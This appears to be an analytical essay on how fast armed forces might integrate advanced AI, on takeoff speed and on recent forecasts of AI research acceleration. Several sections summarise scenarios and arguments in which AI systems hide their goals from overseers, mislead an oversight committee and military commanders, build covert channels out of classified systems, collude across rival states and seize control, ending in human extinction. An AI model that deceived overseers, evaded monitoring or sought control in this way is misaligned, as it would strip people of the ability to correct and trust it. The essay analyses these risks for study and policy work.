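The reassuring view of military AI assumes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both claims. Slow adoption gives officers more time to look for a model's faults, but that time helps only if testing reveals them, and a model that concealed its goals might pass.

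A 2026 exchange with the journalist Derek Thompson exposed another limit. Thompson had asked whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. By Narayanan and Kapoor's account, he agrees with them that AI will affect jobs slowly but is far more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they reply that their argument about misuse never rested on slow adoption, because an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational change. They propose making society more resilient instead, for example by finding and fixing software flaws in hospitals, power grids and government systems.

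That concession applies to AI systems acting against their developers as well as to human attackers. Such a system would need no contract, training course or approval. Cautious procurement limits only the power that officers give to AI, so it can't limit any power a model might take without their permission.

### Early warning against greater exposure

People who prefer a gradual takeoff usually point to the chance to learn. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* lays out the case that a gradual takeoff is the safest route. For armed forces, it would mean that weaker systems fail while people can still recover. If a planning model invents a supply depot during an exercise, the error does little harm, and the staff learn to check the next model's claims. The army can also practise disconnecting its AI, which is hard to plan for without trying it.

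Learning from each generation's failures only works if the failures are visible and people share what they learn. A ministry might classify an accident that would have warned its allies. Christiano also argued that people who are good at stopping small failures early may never see a medium-sized one. In his 2021 story, people fix the faults they notice, and the others remain.

Yudkowsky thinks the warning might not come at all. An AI that could conceal only 95% of what it was doing would expect to be caught, so it would do nothing suspicious. The next model might be able to conceal everything, and its operators would trust it because its predecessor had behaved well. Army officers could give the newer model more authority because of that record.

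The armed forces also become more exposed to AI failures with each model they field, because each one gives them another reason to connect sensors, communications and weapons to software, and to do without the people who used to do the work. In Christiano's 2019 story, the danger point comes when society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. That depends on how much is automated as well as on how capable the models are. A model might be unable to cause a catastrophe from a laboratory server but able to cause one from inside an air defence network. By the definition used here, integration would have given it a dangerous capability. Fielding weaker models could therefore make dangerous capability arrive sooner, and it would be harder to say whether integration came first.

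The balance between warning and exposure probably differs between the four levels of integration. Staff who use a model every day for reports will see it make many mistakes, and the model can do little damage. Giving it authority over forces adds most of the exposure. That also reveals things that office work can't, such as how the model behaves when an enemy is trying to deceive it, but an army can learn much of this from exercises with unarmed equipment. An army that moved quickly at the lower levels and slowly at the highest would get much of the warning with much less risk. But competition pushes armies to move quickly at the highest level too, because faster decisions are most likely to win battles there.

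*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff seems more likely to end well on the whole, though it is not unambiguously safer. This is harder to judge for armed forces, because the AI systems they gain experience with may also control weapons.

### Gradual progress does not make armies keep up

The argument so far rests on the assumption that armed forces field each model before the next one appears. Gradual takeoff, as defined earlier, requires only that each improvement be in use before the next large one. The users could be programmers, banks and advertisers, with no army among them.

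Suppose six models, each clearly more capable than the last, appear one year apart, and only the sixth is dangerous. The sequence takes five years, long enough to count as gradual. An army that needs six months to put a model into its planning systems will have been using the fifth for half a year when the sixth appears. An army that needs three years will only be starting to use the third. The slower army would have the fifth in place before the sixth only if the models appeared at least three years apart, and the sequence would then take at least fifteen years. The example doesn't establish how long armies actually need, but it shows that a gradual takeoff can still be too fast for them to adopt each model before the next one appears.

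Experts also expect a wide gap between what AI can do and what people do with it. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median estimate for the full automation of labour, which requires deployment as well as ability, was 2116. The 69-year difference suggests that many AI researchers think AI could become very capable and still be adopted slowly. It is not a forecast for armies, and the wording of such questions can shift answers by ten to fifteen years.

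In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the defence analyst Paul Scharre disputes that the United States and China are in an AI arms race in the usual sense, noting that AI accounts for roughly 1% of the US defence budget. He sees an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the organisational culture that can absorb the technology. If he is right, better models alone won't decide whether military integration comes before dangerous capability. Armed forces may also keep up in one field and lag badly in another. Scharre expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption in cyberwarfare, which takes place entirely on computers and already moves at machine speed. A force could use last month's model to search for software flaws while its artillery planners use one that is several years old.

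An army that lags behind is still exposed, because even with old AI its weapons are connected to software. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) points out that many drones and other weapons already have fully automated engagement modes. In the example above, the army's officers would have learned to manage the third model. If their government then decided that it could wait no longer and skipped straight to the sixth, the dangerous model would get the third's connections, and the officers would have no experience with the fourth and fifth.

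## The case that militaries integrate AI during the takeoff itself

Some writers expect a government to quickly adopt the newest model for its military in the middle of a takeoff. In their scenario, a model becomes untrustworthy inside a laboratory while people can still stop it. A government racing a rival then connects the model, or its successor, to the armed forces, and after that nobody can stop it. If these writers are right, an army's ordinary delays are a poor guide to what it would do once its leaders believed the next few months would decide the contest.

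### From a committee vote to a robot army

*AI 2027* tells this story in its "race" ending, which begins in October 2027, when the Oversight Committee votes to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain amends the document that describes how the model should behave and retrains the model slightly. The warning signs disappear, but Agent-4's goals do not change.

| Date | Who decides | What the AI gets |
|---|---|---|
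| October 2027 | The Oversight Committee, by six votes to four | Agent-4 keeps running OpenBrain's research |
| November 2027 | OpenBrain and the committee | Its successor, Agent-5, gets more autonomy, including over defence research and cyberattacks on China |
| December 2027 | The US administration | Members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders consult Agent-5 directly |
| 2028 | Senior US commanders | Agent-5 spreads through the armed forces and the arms industry, with fewer humans in the loop |
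| 2029 | The American and Chinese governments | A jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, replaces both countries' systems |
| 2030 | No human | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors |

Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is far better at corporate politics than any person, and it keeps the committee from seeing any evidence that would lead its members to stop. In November, with the Chinese company DeepCent three months behind, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop when America is winning, and he agrees with them.

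By December, almost everyone with access to Agent-5 talks to it for hours a day. Classified work runs on separate, more secure computers, but Agent-5 has built in ways for the copies running there to pass secrets to the others. In 2028 it convinces the US military that China is using DeepCent's models to build new drones, hypersonic missiles and the means to launch a nuclear first strike. It promises that within a few months it can deliver weapons to resist them, and the commanders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop.

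Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. The two countries' AIs have already agreed to support each other against the humans, so each army is rearming on the advice of an AI that has a deal with the other side's. Governments set up special economic zones for the new factories and waive the usual rules there. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month.

### What the armed forces add

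In the scenario, December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control. Agent-5 spreads through the armed forces after that, so a sceptic could argue that humans had already lost control in the laboratory before the whole military buildup.

The notes to *AI 2027* suggest a different reading. Agent-5 decides against an open coup in December because humans could probably still pull the plug. They could also use their greater physical power, including nuclear weapons, to stop Agent-5 permanently or set it back a long time. The military buildup removes these obstacles. Human control is doubtful when military leaders start asking Agent-5 for advice, and gone once their weapons and factories depend on Agent-5. The scenario reaches superintelligence in December 2027, so the advice comes during the takeoff and the weapons arrive a few months after it.

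The most questionable step is how suddenly the military changes. The Department of Defense had been slow to integrate OpenBrain's models even under a high-priority contract designed to avoid some of the usual rules, and by August 2027 it had tried only older ones, for data analysis and surveillance. Within about a year, its commanders hand much of their force to a superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the story would still make sense as written if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many officials already want to believe what it says.

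About 25 tabletop exercises informed the scenario, but they show only how people behave in a game. The forecasters compare predicting this part of the story to predicting a much better chess player's moves. The outcome also depends on a single vote that would have been tied if one member had changed sides.

A more competitive market might change that vote. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only one month behind it going into 2027. A government in that position could drop one company's suspect model and lose little of its lead over China. But the company would have less time to investigate the model, because it would lose first place if it paused for five weeks.

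### The prize that makes haste attractive

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals. A government would connect a model it doesn't understand to its weapons mainly because it hopes to gain that advantage or fears that a rival will. OpenBrain's committee acts on that hope in November 2027, and the commanders act the next year because they fear a rival will gain the advantage.

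Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, discuss this motive in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They distinguish two kinds of lead. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also upend the nuclear balance, perhaps by revealing where submarines are hiding or by stopping every incoming missile.

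They expect the second prize to tempt states into letting AI systems conduct AI research with no human involvement. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of development into a year. They think doing this at full speed with today's safeguards would lead to loss of control by default, but that officials might accept a risk of 10% or more if the alternative was falling behind a rival. For comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

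Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more optimistic about racing in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wanted the United States and its allies to have a lead of a year or more in superintelligence, which he compared to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. He thought a comfortable lead would also leave room to slow down for safety. He expected the American government to be running its own project by 2027 or 2028, in which case laboratories might have no separate military customer to withhold a model from.

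Aschenbrenner also thought the opportunity might not last. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, growth in spending, gains from specialised chips and easy algorithmic improvements may all slow after this decade. A leader who believed this would feel pressure to act soon.

A state could rush to integrate AI into its military even if no one has a decisive lead, because it can't tell how far its rival's laboratories have progressed. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a set of expert papers, considers whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before general AI or from the race itself. The two are hard to separate here, since ambiguity about a rival's progress helps drive a race.

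### Davidson's argument: a cheap way to beat a slow army

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, argues in *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage* that a military could lose to a very small opponent if it adopts technology too slowly.

Davidson expects an intelligence explosion to make technology in general advance faster and faster, and he expects the American government and military to be slow to adopt the results. If technology advances 30 times faster than in recent history, each calendar year brings 30 years of ordinary progress. A military that takes three years to field a new design would then be 90 years behind the frontier, which Davidson rounds to 100. Many air forces still flew biplanes 90 years ago. Even a one-year delay would leave the military 30 years behind.

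The US military spends about $1 trillion a year. Davidson suggests that an opponent with technology 30 to 100 years more advanced could defeat it with a hundredth of that money, or $10 billion. The opponent might be a private company, or a clique inside the government that bypassed normal weapons procurement. Only the military has legitimate authority to procure weapons, but it is too bureaucratic to use the new technology in time, so an illegitimate group could gain the advantage instead.

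Davidson bases his view that the military is slow on what people in Washington tell him. Others share this impression. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a 2025 interview, the former Navy secretary discusses how slow adaptation and a rigid, siloed Pentagon leave the national security establishment unprepared for AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz* raises outdated procurement systems and an attachment to old equipment as possible causes of delay. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for much faster adoption, so three years may be too long for software, though it is short for a new aircraft.

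### How well the arithmetic holds up

The factor of 30 is high but not extreme among people who expect an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. That would be a speed-up of about 33 if it took three years, or 20 if it took five.

Davidson applies one speed-up to all technology, which is harder to defend. Software can improve as fast as someone can write and test it, while a new engine or explosive has to go through physical trials. ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* complains that debates about AI and war invoke "superweapons" too often, and calls for a study of the bottlenecks in each field, such as stealth, robotics and missile defence. An army might be 90 years behind in hacking but only five years behind in artillery, which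 would be a serious weakness but wouldn't make the whole army obsolete.

The calculation also leaves out the challenger's own delay. The gap is the speed-up multiplied by the difference between the two sides' delays. If a private group needs two years to turn designs into working weapons and the military needs three, the group's lead is 30 years, not 90. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly note that Britain introduced the first tanks in the First World War, but Germany adopted them more systematically and had surpassed Britain by the Second. They add that even if a superintelligence designed a missile shield, how fast a country could build it might depend on its existing industry.

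In *AI 2027*, superintelligent designs turn into hardware quickly because two governments waive the rules, investors spend trillions of dollars and displaced workers move to the new zones. A secret group, such as a start-up planning a coup, would have none of that help. It would probably also underestimate the work, since it could easily fall into the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting projects to take less time than they do. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* attributes the American military's excessive faith in new technology partly to this fallacy.

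A 90-year lead also doesn't obviously make victory a hundred times cheaper. It would do so only if ordinary progress raised the military value of a dollar by about 5% a year. At that rate, a 30-year lead would make each dollar less than five times as effective, and the challenger would need over $200 billion. A 30-year lead would give the hundredfold advantage only if the value of a dollar grew by about 17% a year. The Gulf War is some evidence that better technology can be decisive, but the coalition also vastly outspent Iraq, so the war is not evidence that winning is cheap.

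Money may not be the main limit. Ten billion dollars is a quarter of what the fictional OpenBrain spends on computing in 2026. A group planning a takeover would find explosives, weapons test sites and people who could keep the secret harder to get than money.

Nuclear weapons would still work however outdated the rest of the force became, so a foreign challenger would need something close to a strategic monopoly to be safe from them. Perry World House leaves open whether general AI would alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power in more hands. A domestic challenger has much less to fear from nuclear weapons, because a government can hardly use them against its own capital. Davidson's argument is therefore strongest for a domestic coup, particularly one that relied on hacking and cheap drones.

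A smaller gap could still be enough for that. If technology advanced ten times faster than usual, a three-year delay would put the military behind by 30 years of progress at the usual pace.

### Speeding up procurement or slowing down technology

Davidson offers three possible remedies. The first is to make procurement much faster during an intelligence explosion, probably by automating it, so that official forces quickly get new AI systems and the technologies those systems invent. He acknowledges that this is counterintuitive to many people in AI safety, whose instinct is to delay military use. The second is to delay rapid technological progress until procurement is both very fast and safe, which might mean delaying the intelligence explosion itself or the expansion of robot factories that could follow it. The third is better monitoring to make sure nobody is secretly building military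 technology.

His arithmetic gives a sense of how much change the first two would require. If technology advanced 30 times faster than usual, a military would have to complete procurement within four months to stay no more than ten years of ordinary progress behind the frontier. If procurement still took three years, technology could advance only about three times faster than usual without exceeding that gap.

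Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, said in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), a talk to AI researchers and policymakers, that the military must do in months what used to take years, and in days what used to take months. If a three-year purchase took three months, the same speedup would shrink Davidson's 90-year gap to seven and a half years.

Beall also says that nobody in the United States can yet build advanced AI that people can reliably steer. He reconciles the two views by describing two races. America is competing with China for economic and military supremacy, and humanity is racing against the arrival of superintelligence. He wants America to dominate the first race without causing a disaster in the second. He therefore proposes faster military adoption, alignment research funded on the scale of the Manhattan Project, classified tests for loss of control, and a treaty with China.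 He would also prepare to nationalise AI development if it threatened the constitutional order.

The same purchasing system might serve both races. If the Pentagon learns to field a new model in days, it can field a dangerous one just as quickly. Classified tests would help only if they could find a model's hidden goals and officials waited for the results. Beall's deadline of about three years leaves little time to develop such tests.

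### Rapid adoption under supervision

Hendrycks and colleagues try to separate using AI from racing to build superintelligence. They want states to secure their supply of drones and carefully introduce AI into command and control and offensive hacking, but not to seek a strategic monopoly. They expect rivals to sabotage any project that seeks one, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres, and think this threat should deter such projects.

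They would have people explicitly approve severe or escalatory attacks but would not require approval for every minor engagement, because the pace of battle could reduce approval to reflexively clicking "accept, accept, accept". This human check could prevent a "flash war", in which a small AI error leads to destructive reprisals before anyone can intervene.

This kind of supervision guards against mistakes better than against deception. A commander who approves only the large attacks depends on the AI to recognise which attacks are large and to report accurately what the enemy is doing. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the commanders approve the buildup themselves because Agent-5 has misled them about why they need it. Even if they had insisted on approving every strike, they could still have ended up with an arsenal that Agent-5 controlled.

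Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how supervision might gradually weaken without any deception. The reason is much the same as in Christiano's drone story, where no country dares to switch off its military AI alone. The proposal from Hendrycks and colleagues requires officers to keep enough skill and working equipment to manage without the system they supervise. That takes money and sacrifices speed, the things a state in a race would be most reluctant to give up.

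### When slowness is the greater danger, and when haste is

Davidson fears that a small group could use an obedient AI to overpower a state that adopted the technology too slowly. The race ending of *AI 2027* depicts a disobedient AI that gains its weapons because a state adopted it too quickly. Which danger is more pressing depends on whether the newest models do what their operators intend. If they do, every month of military delay helps anyone else who is running them, but if they secretly do not, fast procurement puts an army under the models' control. A small group planning a coup couldn't rely on such models either, though it might not find that out until afterward.

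Suppose, with invented numbers, that fast procurement would cut the chance of a private takeover from 5% to 1%. Suppose also that if the newest model had hidden goals, its developers would regain control half the time without military integration and never with it. Fast procurement then reduces the total risk only if the chance of hidden goals is below 8%. Someone who puts that chance at 20% should therefore disagree with Davidson and want the military to wait.

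Whether militaries face more danger from adopting AI too quickly or too slowly probably changes during a takeoff. Early on, AI systems improve quickly as software, but few factories can build what they design. A private group can't yet raise a modern army, and researchers have had little time to examine the newest model, so haste is the greater danger. If robot factories later turn designs into weapons within months, and researchers have found a reliable way to check a model's goals, a private force becomes the greater danger to a military that still takes three years to buy anything. Hacking is an exception, because a group with the best model could attack within days, so defensive software is the most reasonable thing for a cautious government to buy quickly.

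A government can also buy an AI's inventions without giving the AI any authority. Engineers could take apart an interceptor drone designed by an untrusted model and install simple control software that they wrote themselves. Sabotage might still get through in a complicated design, but inspecting a drone is much easier than inspecting the model. This approach could close some of Davidson's gap.

Faster procurement also gives no protection if the clique controls it. The notes to the other ending of *AI 2027* describe a hypothetical insider who decides to act before the President can order the AIs to be loyal to him personally, and a President who decides to act because nobody elected the company's chief executive. An automated system that delivered new weapons in weeks would arm whichever of them controlled it, unless courts, legislators and ordinary officers could still see the orders and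 refuse them.

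## How fast forecasters expect takeoff to be

The most detailed forecasts put takeoff at nine to eighteen months, with uncertainty ranging from about ten weeks to five years. Forecasters disagree mostly about how much AI already speeds up AI research and how soon a shortage of chips will limit the speed-up. In November 2026, METR published new evidence on the speed-up from eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic.

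### The date takeoff starts and the time it takes

Most surveys ask when advanced AI will arrive, not how long takeoff will last. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting events, said 2047. One person who answers 2050 might expect a six-month takeoff and another a twenty-year one. Someone who answers 2028 might expect a long takeoff because chips will still be scarce.

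A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, is also mainly informative about dates. It includes tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. That would be an important step towards takeoff, but it does not establish how long takeoff would last.

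Survey answers about dates are also unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers' median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys taken a year apart.

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a rare survey about takeoff speed. They asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters to suppose that AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027, and then to estimate the chance that AI progress would become more than three times as fast. Eighteen people are too few to represent the field, but the question would mean the same thing if AI reached that level in 2047 instead.

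### Forecasts of length

*AI 2027* describes a nine-month takeoff, from a superhuman coder in March 2027 to superintelligence in December. A superhuman coder does the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Kokotajlo and colleagues called the scenario's pace of progress over 2027 roughly their median guess, but thought progress could plausibly be about five times slower or faster, so that the same twelve months of progress could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

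The same group later estimated that it would take about 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The economist Li Gan uses that figure in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a study of rules for slowing AI development. The group's estimate is slower than the one in *AI 2027* by more than the difference in months, because it ends at top-expert-dominating AI, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

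In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought asked how much progress better software could bring without additional chips once AI fully automates AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues applied Davidson's simpler "toy model" to the situation in November 2026.

| Forecast | Start | End | Length | Condition |
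|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | 9 months | Nobody slows development |
| AI Futures Project, before November 2026 | Automated Coder | Top-expert-dominating AI | About 18 months | Full speed |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI that fully automates AI research | None fixed | About 60% chance that more than 3 years of progress takes under a year; about 20% for more than 10 years | Better software only |
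| Davidson's toy model | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About a year | A software-only explosion happens |

Davidson and Houlden thought a year of AI progress at more than three times the usual pace was more likely than not, and a year at more than ten times the usual pace was unlikely. *AI 2027* depicts a fiftyfold speed-up in algorithmic progress by September 2027.

### How a takeoff model works

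AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* breaks the takeoff into steps and estimates how long each would take human researchers working only on software, without AI help. It then divides each estimate by the speed-up that AI provides. The speed-up accounts for everything that goes into algorithmic research, including the time experiments take to run, so a tenfold speed-up means ten weeks of normal progress every week.

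If the speed-up rises smoothly from *a* to *b* during a step that would take humans *H* years, the step lasts *H* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) ÷ ln(*b*/*a*) years. This formula gives roughly the scenario's dates when applied to the forecast's central estimates.

| Step | Humans alone | Speed-up, start to end | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 5 months |
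| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3½ months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 2 months |

A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than the best human researcher. The forecast sets that gap at twice the gap between an automated version of a company's median researcher and a superhuman researcher.

The last step requires over 20 times as much work as the first but takes less than half the time, only because of the large speed-ups in the last two rows. If the speed-up stayed at 25, the last two steps would take nine months and almost four years, and the whole takeoff would last about five years instead of ten months. So a takeoff that looks fast in its first few months could still turn out to be gradual.

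Diminishing returns are one factor that could slow takeoff. *AI 2027* considers an AI that makes algorithmic research 100 times faster. If the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 had been halving every year, it would now halve every 3.65 days. But there may be only five to ten halvings left before researchers run into hard limits, which they would reach in 18 to 37 days. A very high speed-up can therefore produce a short burst of progress followed by a plateau.

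Before software progress reaches its limits, whether it speeds up depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than ideas get harder to find. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson capture this in a single number, usually called *r*, which is the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of the total research effort put into it so far. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling efficiency doubles the rate of research. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before, and the eleventh takes less than a third as long as the first. If *r* is 0.8, the eleventh takes almost six times as long as the first.

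Eth and Davidson thought *r* could well be above one. The estimates come from past human research on software, and the same number may not hold for AI researchers working on the problems humans left unsolved.

### How much depends on chips

Gan's model also accounts for the supply of computing power. The speed of research depends on how capable the current AI is and how much computing power the laboratory uses for research. Quadrupling that computing power doubles the speed. In his main scenario, computing power doubles every six months, and research with the same number of chips is ten times as fast with the AI at the end of takeoff as with the AI at the start. He chose these settings to fit AI Futures Project's estimates, so the total of 18 months is an input to his model.

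The model is still useful for showing when progress happens. On Gan's capability scale, the first quarter of the increase takes about 11 months, the second 4 months, the third 2 months and the last 1 month. People living through the first year might reasonably call it gradual.

It also estimates the effects of chips and the feedback loop separately. If computing power kept growing but better models gave no further help with research, the same climb would take about 30 months. If models kept helping but the laboratory got no new chips, it would take about 32 months. With neither new chips nor further help from models, it would take nearly seven years.

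Gan assumes that a laboratory can always substitute better AI researchers for chips at the same rate. People who think chips are the bottleneck disagree. An AI researcher can come up with many ideas quickly, but the ideas still need testing. Some techniques that help small models fail in large ones, so the laboratory has to run some tests at full scale, which ties up thousands of chips for weeks however clever the researcher is.

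Their opponents, including Alexander, reply that smarter researchers get more out of the same chips because they can stop bad runs early and learn more from small models. *AI 2027* relies on this argument when it gives research taste so much importance.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how easily researchers' labour can replace computing power. A value below one means that a shortage of chips eventually caps progress. One version of the calculation gave about 2.6, but a version that allowed for the growing cost of experiments near the frontier gave about zero. These results point to opposite conclusions about an intelligence explosion, and both use data from only four companies.

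Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) are similarly cautious in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They think a chip shortage and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could dampen any acceleration, though they find at least some speed-up plausible.

### Measurements before November 2026

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so the figure could be too high, and there is no outside count to compare it with.

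That September, Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. The two findings are compatible, because if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work overall would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Automating a task further helps less as the remaining tasks take up more of the total time.

Cunningham and colleagues argued the same month that the feedback from AI into AI research was still too weak to sustain itself. It would sustain itself only if each improvement caused another at least as large, without additional people or chips. An AI can make researchers much faster and still fall short of that standard.

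Events had also moved more slowly than the AI Futures Project predicted. When the group graded *AI 2027*, it found that reality had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A critic quoted on Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's help to researchers, the measure closest to takeoff, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. A reply on the same page noted that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction.

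### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look so far at how much AI speeds up AI research. From mid-August to late October, the equivalent of two and a half people at METR conducted about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models.

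METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (METR's 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to scale up its training runs faster, and guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

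The result is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the lower figure might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

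Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it would risk giving competitors a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of its conclusions, including that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, and that the pace could increase further by default. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's own team disagreed about some of the conclusions.

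METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, saying she thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold that its policy calls "dramatic acceleration", in a comment quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

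Part of the difference between September and November comes from three unreleased models in METR's data, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

### Why researchers can be 12 times as productive and progress only twice as fast

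*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic employees who use the company's most capable internal model say they are on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with Mythos 5, they said about six times. These figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people tend to overestimate their own productivity gains. But the difference between 12 and 2 is directly relevant to the argument about chips.

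Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's findings imply AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' productivity, and productivity has risen twelvefold, as employees report, the power is about 0.2. Researchers who were 100 times as productive would then make progress only 2.7 times as fast, which would be a severe bottleneck. If the employees are exaggerating and the true gain is threefold, the power is almost 0.5, and researchers who were 100 times as productive would make progress about nine times as fast. Given the same measured pace, a smaller self-reported gain would therefore be better evidence for a fast takeoff than a larger one.

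The calculation is crude because most employees had only just begun using the newest model, and its help would take months to show up in its successors' scores. METR did not see evidence of bottlenecks large enough to prevent further progress. According to Mowshowitz, though, Anthropic's redactions include the analysis of individual bottlenecks.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that benchmarks can measure this kind of progress at all. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their employees use AI. For OpenAI, he looks at the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark trend would imply. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and that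 real work is messier.

Naam and METR could both be right, because METR's main estimate covers well-specified tasks at one company and Naam's covers messy work at others. Anthropic has not published task data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't run Naam's test there. If his finding holds at Anthropic too, forecasts based on benchmark scores will overestimate the speed of takeoff, because running a research programme largely involves poorly specified tasks.

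### How the forecasts changed

AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times, in both directions.

- In December 2025, AI Futures Project published a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, partly because the new one assumed less help from AI before that point.
- In April 2026, AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.
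- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their estimates slightly. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.
- In November, all of the group's forecasters expected that milestone to arrive at some point in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

METR's report was the biggest reason for the last change. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. A miss that large is a reason to distrust the old model and to be less confident in forecasts made from a patched version a few days later. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made errors, but they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

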